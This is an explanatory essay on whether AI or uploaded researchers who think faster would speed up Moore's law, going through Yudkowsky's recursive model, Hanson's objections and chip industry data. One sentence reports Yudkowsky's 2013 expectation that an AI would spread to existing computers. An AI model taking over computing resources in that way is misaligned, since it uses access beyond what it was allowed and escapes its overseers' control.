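# Would faster researchers speed up Moore's law?

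## What is the question, and what is Moore's law?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which for most of the past half-century has been about two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that a chip uses to compute and store data. People also use the name more loosely for the exponential improvement of computing hardware in general. The law describes what engineers, factories and suppliers have achieved rather than something derived from physics, and it doesn't explain why the industry moves at that pace.

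Suppose every engineer and scientist who works on chips thought ten times faster, while the furnaces, printing machines, building sites and budgets stayed the same. How long would the next generation of chips take? Chipmakers bring out a wholly new manufacturing process about every three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The next one would arrive in less than four months if thinking took up all of that time, but would still take three years if thinking took up none of it. If the engineers instead thought ten times slower, the same two assumptions would give thirty years and three years. Neither extreme is believable, and people disagree about where between them the truth lies.

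The thought experiment distinguishes calendar time, which clocks measure and which is the same for everyone, from subjective time, which is time as a mind experiences it. The two normally match, but someone who thinks ten times faster than normal experiences ten subjective years in one calendar year. For an engineer thinking at that speed, a factory test that takes one calendar week means ten subjective weeks of waiting.

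The question comes from a debate about an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next come sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. AIs that design chips could run on the faster chips they designed, think faster, and perhaps finish the next chip sooner.

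Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, recalls in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that he questioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2001 about a graph of Moore's law. The graph had one unbroken line, along which a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, later became a thousand times as powerful, and later still a billion times. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the line past the point where minds with that much computing power existed. Kurzweil answered off the cuff that such minds were what would keep the law going. Yudkowsky concluded that the pace is "a function of the engineers", so faster engineers would produce a faster law. His opponents reply that faster thinking does not speed up factories, capital or physical experiments.

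### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, directed research and development at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he explained that putting more components on one piece of silicon made each component cheaper, but only up to a point, because crowded chips were more often defective and the waste raised costs. At any given date, then, a certain number of components per chip gave the lowest cost per component. That number was 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore extended the trend for ten years and arrived at 65,000 components by 1975. He later said he had "blindly extrapolated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015).

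The forecast held up well over the next ten years. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had packed the components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100 that Moore credited to the "cleverness" of circuit and device designers, who had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on isolating components from one another. He thought such savings could contribute another factor of four at most, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two by the end of the decade.

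In the 1975 figures, cleverness contributed more than either larger chips or finer lines. This doesn't show that ideas drove the law, because larger chips and finer lines took ideas too, and the split doesn't measure how much of the sixteen years engineers spent thinking and how much they spent waiting for results. The two-year version of the law became a target for the industry, and the Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History* describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

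### Three trends under one name

Writers now use "Moore's law" to describe improvement in at least three quantities: the number of transistors on a chip, the serial speed of a processor (how fast it completes steps that must be done in order), and price-performance (how much computation a fixed sum of money buys). All three improved together for decades, but they no longer do.

Transistor counts have stayed closest to the law. Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, which uses data collected by the computational scientist Karl Rupp, gives 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* puts the record as of December 2025 at 184 billion for a commercial microprocessor, Apple's M3 Ultra, and 208 billion for a graphics processor (GPU, the type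 of chip that does most AI work), Nvidia's B100. Going from 58.2 billion to 184 billion in four years means a doubling in about 2.4 years, though two data points are too few to establish a trend.

These totals somewhat overstate progress in the underlying technology. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's chips had grown close to the largest area that the printing machines can expose, and that the company began joining several pieces of silicon into one processor with its 2024 Blackwell generation, which includes the B100. Joining pieces raises the transistor count without making any transistor smaller. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, suggested in 2023 that transistor counts were doubling only about every three years, according to TechRadar's *Where we stand after 60 years of Moore’s Law*.

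Chipmakers are running out of room to shrink transistors. Imec, a Belgian research institute whose roadmap the industry follows, expects the distance between neighbouring transistors to stay at 42 nanometres from about 2030 until at least 2035, Tom's Hardware reports. Further density is to come from stacking transistors and from more compact circuit blocks. Names such as "2-nanometre" don't help to track these changes, since no part of the chip has that size, as Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) points out. Sources disagree about whether Moore's law still holds because they measure different things. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of chips built from materials a few atoms thick, says the law "no longer governs" transistor scaling, while PCIM says it still holds. They can both be right, since the review is about the size of transistors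 and PCIM is about the number on the largest products. Moore's own 1965 measure was the number of components per chip at which each one costs least, and by that measure the law is doing worse than the counts suggest. Imec's *Is Moore's law dead?* concedes that smaller chips are no longer always cheaper.

Serial speed stalled around 2004. Until then, each time engineers shrank a transistor they could also lower its voltage and run it faster without producing more heat per unit of area. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) dates the change to the early 2000s, when voltages nearly stopped falling and clock frequencies stopped rising. The fastest desktop chips of 2004 ran at nearly 4 billion cycles a second, and leading phone and laptop chips of late 2025 peak at 4 to 5 billion, so frequency has not doubled in two decades.

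Chips do get more done per cycle than they used to, so a single stream of instructions still finishes somewhat sooner. But when 10-nanometre chips were about to appear, Rupp observed in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* that extra transistors were going into more processor cores, and that the remaining gains on single-stream tests came mainly from compilers, the programs that translate source code for the machine, which could now spread the work out. AI hardware has the same limitation. *Exstill* (2026), which studies how efficiently one chip can produce the next piece of a language model's output, finds that a new generation's additional transistors do little to shorten a chain of small operations that depend on one another when they are used, as usual, for more parallel arithmetic.

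Price-performance has held up best of the three, at least for AI. Over the longer record, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the research institute Epoch AI, found a doubling every 2.46 years for GPUs in general and every 2.07 years for those that machine-learning researchers used. More recently, Epoch AI weighted each AI chip by how much buyers spent on it and found that performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is a doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled annually as Blackwell chips took over the market, so these three years are a poor guide to the long run.

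Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Peak performance doubled every 1.43 years for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, the less precise format that AI mostly uses, and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit performance of each year's best chip grew 68.7% annually, slightly below the rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, at the height of Moore's law. But launch prices also rose 14.8% a year, so performance per dollar grew more slowly, by 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31% for 32-bit, doubling about every 2.0 and 2.5 years. The per-dollar figures exclude about a third of the chips because the researchers could find no reliable price for them.

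Much of this progress came from better design rather than smaller transistors. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and units specialised in matrix arithmetic in 2017, which together raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Memory has improved more slowly. In the same dataset, the rate at which a GPU can fetch data from its external memory doubled only every 3.41 years, and *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the cost per byte of DRAM, the standard main memory of computers, has been flat for over a decade. Both performance studies use the peak figures in manufacturers' specifications, which real programs seldom reach.

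Anyone who claims that faster researchers would speed up Moore's law therefore has to say which trend they mean. Price-performance determines how much AI a given budget can run. Once a single AI's work can't be split into more parallel pieces, serial speed matters more for how fast it can think.

### How a new generation of chips comes about

Behind all of these curves lies a sequence of stages, and most of the companies involved specialise in one or two of them.

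1. **Research.** Scientists at universities, at companies and at institutes such as imec look for transistor structures and materials that would allow denser or more efficient circuits.
2. **Process development.** Engineers at a chipmaker such as TSMC, Intel or Samsung turn the chosen structure into a manufacturing recipe, which they try out and correct on test wafers, the silicon discs that hold many chips at once.
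3. **Tool making.** Equipment companies build the machines that the recipe calls for, among them the lithography machines of the Dutch firm ASML, which print circuit patterns with light.
4. **Chip design.** Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple work out the circuits of a particular product, assemble them from standard blocks and check them in software.
5. **Building the fab.** Construction crews put up the factory, or convert an old one, and technicians install the tools.
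6. **Volume production.** The fab runs the recipe on wafer after wafer, its engineers raise the share of chips that work, and assembly plants package the result.

The stages overlap in practice, since tool makers and designers start long before the recipe is final, but every stage is necessary. The essayist Gwern, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, considers what would happen if either end of the sequence disappeared. Without research, manufacturers could cut costs somewhat further in existing factories, and then progress would stop. Without fabs, research could continue, but people would have to make every chip by hand in small batches, and the knowledge would have little practical use. Moore's law therefore depends on both research and fabs, but we can't infer from this how much time each takes.

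That depends partly on how much of the work is serial. Work is serial when each step needs the result of the one before, and parallel when people or machines can do the steps at the same time. Process development involves both kinds of work. An engineer has to measure what one correction to a recipe did before sensibly choosing the next, but twenty teams can test twenty recipes in the same week. Hiring more researchers speeds up the parallel part and does little for the serial part. Making the existing researchers faster shortens the thinking in every step, serial or parallel, but doesn't change the time spent on the machines.

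In its pure form, the thought experiment changes only the researchers' speed. They have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, but sooner. Someone with better judgement might pick the right recipe on the third attempt instead of the tenth, and so skip seven rounds of test wafers that a faster colleague would have to wait for. So even if faster researchers would gain little, better ones might still gain a good deal, because they would need fewer experiments. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes larger brains, faster brains and better mind designs, and expects an AI to be able to invest in all three.

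## Why would faster researchers speed up Moore's law?

The engineers behind Moore's law have always thought at the same speed, so nobody has seen what would happen to the trend if they thought faster. The argument that it would speed up assumes that each doubling takes a certain amount of research time, measured in the researchers' subjective time as they think, build and test. Researchers who did all of this twice as fast would then finish a doubling in half the calendar time. If they ran on the chips they design, they would also speed up with every doubling.

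### From a mailing list to an essay

Similar ideas appeared well before *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff estimated that self-improving AI would arrive between 1991 and 2045, and he wrote in the abstract that he expected "extremely rapid technological growth". In an essay that circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people can try out ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can try them out on animals, and that machines that ran such trials even faster would speed up progress again.

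The arithmetic comes from a November 1996 argument on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology. Robin Hanson, who later became an economist, suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, answered in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that an explosion needed only "recursive Moore's Law", not extra smartness. He reasoned that computer power doubles every two years, and therefore every two subjective years for whoever does the research. Once computers matched the researchers who design them, the doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on, so computer power would reach infinity after four years.

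Objections came in the same thread within two days. Hanson (1996) wanted a more detailed argument for the second step, from years to subjective years. William Kitchen (1996) supplied one: designers' minds don't improve along with the chips, so a doubling takes two years at constant mental speed, and faster designers should need two years of their own time. He then rejected this argument because computers already help to design computers, through tools such as layout programs and simulators, and the number of designers had grown considerably over the decades. The two years therefore already included a growing amount of help. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to bring a shorter doubling time that would again stay constant. Eugene Leitl (1996) disputed even the first step, because memory bandwidth was hardly rising and he expected progress to come in jumps and then stall at the limits of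 printing circuits with light.

In the same week, Yudkowsky (1996) used *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* to announce the essay that made the argument known. In a later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) asks, "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?" In *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, the blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) copied the passage that follows this question. In it, the intervals shrink from two years to one year, then six months, then three months, and the end point falls in 2021.

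*Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a letter from late November 1996, shows where such dates came from. Yudkowsky assumed that the human brain performs 10^17 operations a second and that computers of the day performed 10^12. Closing that gap takes nearly 17 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each, and the shrinking intervals then add another three years, which gives roughly his date of 2025. In the same letter, he calls the argument "totally implausible" for two opposite reasons. The first is that bacteria also double at regular intervals, yet a dish of them never outweighs the world after four days, and the second is that bacteria can't think.

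The dates have passed, but this counts mainly against how Yudkowsky chose the starting point, which is a separate claim from the compounding. The intervals start shrinking only once computers can do the researchers' work, and he assumed they could do it as soon as they had as much raw computing power as a brain. By 2013 he strongly disagreed with that method of dating AI.

### Deriving the model

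Yudkowsky (2008) expressed the slogan as an equation in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. In 2013 he cited a 1999 model by the roboticist Hans Moravec as another example.

Let s be the speed of computers, t calendar time, and R the research curve, which gives the speed that engineers reach after a given amount of research. In our world the curve has been roughly exponential, so with suitable units

s = R(t) = e^t.

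Human researchers experience one subjective year per calendar year, so the record fits two hypotheses equally well. Hardware may improve exponentially with calendar time, or with the subjective time that researchers put in. Yudkowsky prefers the second hypothesis because research causes better chips and the passage of calendar time doesn't. If y is the total subjective time spent on research, the curve becomes s = R(y) = e^y for both slow and fast researchers.

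The two kinds of researcher differ in how quickly y accumulates. For humans it grows by one year per year. Engineers who run on chips of speed s live through s years per calendar year, so for them dy/dt = s. Putting the research curve in place of s gives

dy/dt = e^y.

To solve it, divide both sides by e^y and integrate. The result is e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant that depends on the starting point, and therefore

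y = −ln(C − t) and s = 1/(C − t).

This curve is a hyperbola, and the speed of computers grows without limit as t approaches the date C. An exponential also becomes enormous eventually, but it is finite on any given date.

To put the date in months, suppose a doubling takes 18 months of research and the engineers start at human speed. The function e^t doubles every ln 2 (about 0.69) units of time, so one unit is 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. With a starting speed of 1, C equals one unit, so computing speed becomes infinite after about 26 months.

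The more familiar version gives 36 months. Speeds double after 18 months; the engineers, now twice as fast, need only 9 months for the next doubling, then 4.5, then 2.25, and the whole series adds up to 36. Yudkowsky presents both this sum and the differential equation in 2013, although they imply different dates. The dates differ because the engineers in the sum switch to faster chips only after each doubling is complete, while those in the equation benefit from every small improvement as soon as they make it.

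| Computer speed (start = 1) | Human engineers | Engineers on their own chips, upgraded at each doubling | Engineers on their own chips, upgraded continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 4 | 36 months | 27 months | 19.5 months |
| 8 | 54 months | 31.5 months | 22.7 months |
| 16 | 72 months | 33.8 months | 24.3 months |
| 1,024 | 180 months | just under 36 months | just under 26 months |

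Chips come out in generations, so the stepped version is closer to how the industry works. In both versions, though, the first few doublings take nearly all the calendar time, because the engineers are still only a few times faster than people. The model is also most plausible during this period.

### What has to speed up

The engineers in the 2008 model are uploads, people whose brains run as software. For the equation to hold, Yudkowsky also explicitly assumed that everyone else runs on the same chips, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for the factories. He assumed that robotics improves at the same rate as the chips, so that the uploads have hands and sensors to match their speed, and that the technology hasn't reached a physical limit.

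Yudkowsky also assumed that more parallel hardware could still make the uploads think faster. A brain does many things at once, so adding parallel processors to a computer that simulates one can speed up the simulation, until every part of the brain that can work simultaneously is doing so. Beyond that point, more parallel hardware would allow more uploads, but the existing ones would think no faster. The assumption matters a good deal now that serial speed has stalled and most of the progress is in parallel arithmetic.

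Together, the assumptions move an entire economy into computer time. Its inhabitants would still see Moore's law take 18 of their months per doubling, but the planets would appear to move more slowly. The model can't settle the original thought experiment, in which only the engineers speed up, because Yudkowsky speeds up the furnaces too. Someone who doubts that the speed of thinking determines the speed of progress can accept all of his mathematics and still reject the assumption that everything else keeps up.

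He used it to show the difference between a single gain and a feedback loop, not as a forecast, and called it "not the tiniest bit realistic". His other illustration is about money. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 annually, and spends the $500. Their cumulative earnings now rise by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000, which is still linear growth. Someone who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests four-fifths of the interest has savings that grow exponentially, at 4% a year, because the reinvested interest earns interest too.

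The same test applies to chips. If the uploads ran on chips from six doublings in the future, without any of the knowledge that went into them, they would live 64 times faster, and hardware progress per calendar year would rise 64-fold. Yudkowsky guessed that giving ordinary human engineers much newer computers would have little effect. He concluded that running Intel's engineers on computers is different from giving them computers to use.

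### When the research curve isn't exponential

The model doesn't require R to remain exponential forever, and nobody expects it to. To use the model, one draws the curve expected for human researchers, relabels its horizontal axis as subjective time, and solves dy/dt = R(y).

Yudkowsky's example was a world of human researchers in which chips would stop improving in 2020 and start again after a hard-won breakthrough in 2030. For the uploads, R is then flat over the same ten subjective years, so they live through the stagnation at whatever multiple of human speed they had reached when it began. If it begins after their first doubling, it lasts five calendar years. If it begins after the sixth, when they are 64 times as fast as people, it lasts about eight weeks, and after the tenth, less than four days. The same technical obstacle can therefore cause a serious delay if it appears early and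 a negligible one if it appears late. An obstacle that no amount of research could overcome would end the speedup, leaving the uploads at a high but constant speed. Yudkowsky expected physical limits to end the process in some such way, since known physics doesn't allow infinite computation in a finite time.

The effect of uploads depends as much on the shape of the curve as on its interruptions. If human researchers achieved only linear improvement, so that R(y) is proportional to y, uploads would turn it into exponential growth. If hardware improved with the square root of research time, uploads would make its growth linear. If it improved with the square, hardware performance would reach infinity, as it does when R(y) is exponential. Each further unit of research takes 1/R(y) of calendar time, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date if and only if these times shrink quickly enough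 to have a finite sum.

This gives some force to a challenge that Yudkowsky issued in 2013. He supposed that behind Moore's law lies a difficulty curve, which describes how much more knowledge and effort each improvement demands. Any reasonable curve, he argued, will produce an explosion once the researchers run on computers, and a smooth curve that prevents the explosion will wrongly imply that human engineers never managed exponential progress. Within the model he is right, because to avoid infinity R has to grow roughly in proportion to research time, or more slowly, and engineers working at constant speed on such a curve would have produced nothing like Moore's law. The explosion could still be prevented if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just when AIs took over the research, but Yudkowsky regards that as an unsupported coincidence. He adds that a jump in difficulty at some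 random later date would leave all the gains made up to then.

However, the challenge assumes that only research time grew, so Kitchen's remark about the number of designers matters. If the industry kept multiplying its researchers, total research grew exponentially while each researcher thought at the usual speed. Exponential progress could then come from a much flatter research curve, perhaps one flat enough to prevent the explosion. We can't determine how flat the curve is from the smooth record of chip speeds unless we also know how much research went in.

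### Faster, without reaching infinity

Yudkowsky defends a qualitative prediction, not the 36 months as an estimate. In 2013 he grants that a real curve might not look even roughly hyperbolic before it met physical limits. He predicts that if chips follow Moore's law when researchers' brains run at a constant speed, then researchers who can use their gains to speed themselves up should produce a new Moore's law far faster than the old one. He argued this against Kurzweil's suggestion that superintelligent researchers would merely continue the existing trend.

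Yudkowsky considers the extreme case of minds that think a million times faster than ours. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and pass on signals at no more than 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. The brain also gives off about a million times as much heat per operation as thermodynamics requires at room temperature. Thinking could therefore run about a million times faster without breaking any physical law, as long as it doesn't have to wait for the outside world. Minds at that speed would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky asks whether they would still take a year and a half to produce their next generation of computers.

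A year and a half would be about 1.5 million years for researchers running a million times faster. It's very hard to believe that they would spend all of it on one generation of hardware, so the example is a strong objection to the view that calendar time itself causes progress. It's much less informative about moderate speeds. Someone might accept that a million subjective years would be enough to find a way of building chips without slow factories, and still think that engineers running at ten times human speed would mostly wait for today's equipment. The example also doesn't show that hardware progress would speed up in proportion to the researchers. If the million-fold researchers needed one calendar month per generation, hardware would improve 18 times faster than now, which is a large speedup but far less than a million-fold.

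Yudkowsky argues that hiring more people is a poor substitute for faster researchers, because extra staff do little for work that must be done in sequence. He defines time, as an economic resource, as the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, and somebody had to discover electricity before others could use that knowledge to invent the transistor. Computers are very good at long sequences. If people had talked without a pause for the past 150,000 years, at one utterance every five seconds, their conversation would contain about 10^12 statements in a row. A processor from 2013 performs about 10^14 operations in a row in a day, though each is far simpler than a statement.

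He finds some evidence for this in Intel's behaviour. The company spent about 17% of its sales on research and development, so it could have doubled the number of its researchers, though with difficulty, to try to bring out chips twice as fast. It didn't, and he infers that Intel expected its largest returns from discoveries that could only follow the current ones. This is plausible, but Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere, as Carl Shulman pointed out in comments on a draft of the paper. Serial work also includes tests and construction as well as thought, a problem that Yudkowsky raises when he considers slow hands and sensors.

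By 2013 he had also stopped believing that Moore's law would be an important part of an intelligence explosion. He expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms. He also thought that an AI would spread to existing computers rather than wait for new chips from a factory, an investment with "such a slow timescale" that an AI would turn to it only when it had no other options left. He had changed his mind about what AIs would choose to do, but he kept the claim that faster researchers would make hardware improve faster.

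### A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguish the speed explosion in this model, in which minds of the same quality run faster and faster, from the intelligence explosion that Good had in mind, in which minds design better minds. Chalmers thinks that either could in principle occur without the other, though they could also reinforce each other.

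An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion depend on different premises. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers says the key question for an intelligence explosion is whether an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Nobody has a good way of measuring that. A speed explosion needs only two links, from research time to faster chips and from faster chips to faster minds, and we at least have a long record that bears on the first. The speed argument therefore suited Yudkowsky in 1996. Hanson had said that smartness might become harder and harder to increase, and "recursive Moore's Law" avoided that difficulty because it didn't require smartness to increase.

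By 2008 he thought it left out the interesting part. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, he noted, but can't do in four years what a human does in one. If extra time can't make up for a worse mind, speed is a poor stand-in for intelligence, and a model with faster researchers probably understates what better researchers could do.

In the comments below *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson criticised the model on economic grounds. He called it "extremely stark" and complained that it left out the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models, which normally track capital and labour separately, along with the share of output that people save and invest. The 2008 equation has only one variable, y, and omits the cost of a new factory. Hanson did not object to rapid growth itself. His own 1998 model, which treats computers as capital that can do skilled work by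 running emulated brains, has the world economy doubling in a matter of months. Growth accelerates drastically in that model, but nothing becomes infinite at any date.

Hanson also complained that "recursion" could mean either growth that accelerates or a loop in which each factor encourages the next, and that such a loop doesn't always make growth accelerate. Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither. By adding a recursion, he meant changing a process that would follow y = F(t) so that it follows dy/dt = F(y) instead. This need not lead to an explosion, and the process can be stuck for a billion years if F is flat or bounded.

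The reply makes the word precise but doesn't add the missing items. Whether a real chip industry with faster engineers would come close to following dy/dt = F(y) depends on how much of the work speeds up when the engineers do, and the substitution assumes that all of it does. Hanson wrote that the idea could perhaps be clear in a very simple model, but he didn't see how to extend it to more realistic ones.

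## Can the historical curve show what drives it?

The record of Moore's law can't show whether progress depends on calendar time or on researchers' subjective time, because the two have always passed at the same rate. Economists call this an identification problem. The two explanations differ in their predictions only if researchers start to think at a different speed, as in Yudkowsky's model of engineers who run on their own chips.

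Breaks in the trend don't show whether it depends on how fast engineers think or on calendar time. The doubling time lengthened from one year to about two in the 1970s, and serial speed stalled around 2004. Engineers didn't think more slowly after those dates and the calendar didn't change, so something else must have caused the breaks. Comparing industries doesn't settle the question either, because brewers and chip engineers think at the same speed and use the same calendar, but the cost of beer falls far more slowly than the cost of transistors.

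### What Kurzweil's answer requires

The graph that Yudkowsky questioned in 2001 continued at the old rate into a period for which the two explanations would give different predictions. Yudkowsky took Kurzweil's answer to mean that the trend was the primary fact, and that superintelligent machines would turn out to be whatever would keep the trend going. He also thought of a defence Kurzweil hadn't offered, which was that it might be safer to rely on the trend because Moore's law has survived several changes of hardware, whereas nobody has experience of superintelligence.

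Kurzweil also seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them, so the pace in calendar time would stay the same. Yudkowsky stresses that Kurzweil was replying off the cuff and may have changed his mind since, so it would be unfair to treat this as his permanent position.

Suppose that a doubling always takes 18 calendar months and that the researchers' speed doubles with the chips. Chips must then become so much harder to improve that each doubling takes twice as much subjective time as the one before. Researchers a thousand times faster than people would need about 1,500 subjective years for one doubling, and the last doubling before they reached a billion times human speed would take them roughly 800 million. Hardware that had improved exponentially with research time would have to start improving linearly just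 when the machines took over. If more powerful computers ran more minds instead of faster ones, improving chips would have to become hard enough to occupy a billion times as many researchers.

Yudkowsky saw no support for this kind of coincidence. In a blog post, however, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives a general argument that smarter designers might gain little from their intelligence. It points out that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. If designing machines resembles chess, exponentially more intelligent designers would make only linear progress. CITP illustrates this with a model in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and so barely faster than linearly.

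This doesn't support Kurzweil's graph, because if hardware followed such a model, progress would fall far below Moore's law. Progress would stay on the graph only if the extra difficulty exactly cancelled the researchers' extra speed, and diminishing returns in general give no reason to expect that. The chess comparison also depends on how playing strength is measured. A player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their games, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. A steady rise in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds.

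### Extrapolating curves or modelling causes

Yudkowsky connects the disagreement to two established ideas about forecasting. The first is the outside view, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described in 1993. A forecaster who takes the outside view looks at how similar cases turned out and ignores the details that make the present case seem special. For example, people who imagine in detail how they will do their Christmas shopping usually finish later than they predict. They predict better by asking when they finished last year.

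In 2008, Hanson applied the outside view to future growth, using the record of earlier accelerations rather than a theory of how AIs improve themselves. He counted four times when a much faster kind of growth had begun: the appearance of animal brains, then humans, then farming, then industry. From this pattern, he estimated that the economy would double every week to month after the next such transition.

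Hanson objects to such theories on methodological grounds in *Test Near, Apply Far*, a December 2008 blog post included in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argues that new concepts are far too easy to invent, so people should first test them on familiar cases where there is plenty of evidence. Someone with a theory of how Einstein reached his insights should see whether it also explains ordinary insights, because there have been very few Einsteins. Similarly, an astronomer who explains the great voids in space by a new kind of matter should try to find or make some nearby. For remote and unfamiliar subjects, Hanson thinks we should rely on concepts that have already proved useful.

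Yudkowsky's difficulty curve is vulnerable to this objection. Nobody has a unit for how difficult a chip is or how much knowledge it takes to build one, whereas transistors can be counted. He raises the problem himself in an imagined dialogue, where a sceptic asks who measures these quantities and how many other invisible curves would give different answers. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and can easily go wrong.

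In reply, he cites the economist Robert Lucas, who in 1976 criticised the use of past regularities to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas's example was the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. It seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern came from years in which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped doing so in order to reduce unemployment, employers and employees began to expect continuing inflation and planned for it. The curve shifted, and in the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

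According to the Lucas critique, a regularity may fail when people change the conditions that produced it, so predicting the effect of the change requires a model of the underlying causes. For Moore's law, the condition is that the researchers have human brains. Yudkowsky thinks it makes no sense to extend the curve into a period when they don't, just as it made no sense to extend the old Phillips curve after the Federal Reserve changed its policy.

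Yudkowsky's best objection to the outside view is that its users can't agree on which past cases are similar. Kurzweil compared the future of AI with the recent history of Moore's law, Hanson compared it with farming and industry, and someone in an online discussion compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have always been wrong. All three took an outside view, but their forecasts were incompatible. Yudkowsky also argues that the method works well for Christmas shopping because this year's closely resembles last year's, and that we should trust it less when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another.

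In the comments on *Test Near, Apply Far*, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson answered that some imaginable observers might not have had enough evidence to do it well. This concession matters because AI might be a comparable change, but it doesn't show that those observers would have predicted better with an untested theory.

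The next day, in *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky argued that even a concept that passes Hanson's test may be only one of many that fit the data. His example was a model from the economics of growth in which people create ideas by combining existing ones three at a time. Just 100 ideas allow 161,700 combinations, so the model implies that progress depends on the number of people exploring ideas, not the number of ideas available. Any other theory in which ideas outnumber the people who could use them would fit equally well, so the fit is no evidence that ideas arise in threes. He argued that Moore's law has the same problem, since computing power may grow with calendar time, with investment that itself grows exponentially, or with the efforts of researchers who think at a certain speed.

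Hanson asked whether this was supposed to show that growth economics was useless, or that Yudkowsky's own concepts were just as good. It shows neither. It weakens Yudkowsky's position as much as Hanson's, because if the historical record fits three readings equally well, it can't establish the one about researchers.

The Lucas critique is similarly limited here, because it gives us a reason to expect that the curve might shift but doesn't show how far or in which direction. To predict that, Yudkowsky needs a research curve that would stay the same when the researchers speed up, and the historical relation between research time and chip performance may be no more fundamental than the Phillips curve. Kitchen points out that computers already helped to design computers, and *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blog post, adds that the engineers' education and culture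 improved too. We therefore can't simply treat the steady trend as the output of fixed minds.

### A target for the industry

The smooth curve might also result from planning. In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match what the industry expected from Moore's law, even as the difficulty of improving chips rose unevenly. The curve would then be smooth because of Intel's budget decisions, and we could infer little from it about how hard chips were to improve. He thinks this is testable, since someone at Intel would have had to make those decisions, but he didn't see how to check it with easily available data.

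People in the industry have often described the law as a target. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) quotes Moore as saying the law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. The American chipmakers' trade association published a technology roadmap with a new generation every three years, and everyone knew that a company that left this curve would fall behind. The 1994 roadmap, which looked ahead to 2010, explicitly assumed that Moore's law would continue, so the reasoning was partly circular, with companies planning around a forecast that took the trend for granted. Carver Mead, a computer scientist who had calculated early on how far transistors could shrink, went further and said the law was about human belief. In his account, Moore's observation gave engineers permission to believe that progress would continue, so they worked to make it happen.

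Moore later repeated the point, and Van Gerven quotes him in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* as saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". These statements are good evidence that companies used the law in planning, but weaker evidence of how much it affected the pace of improvement, because neither man could know how fast chips would have improved without a target.

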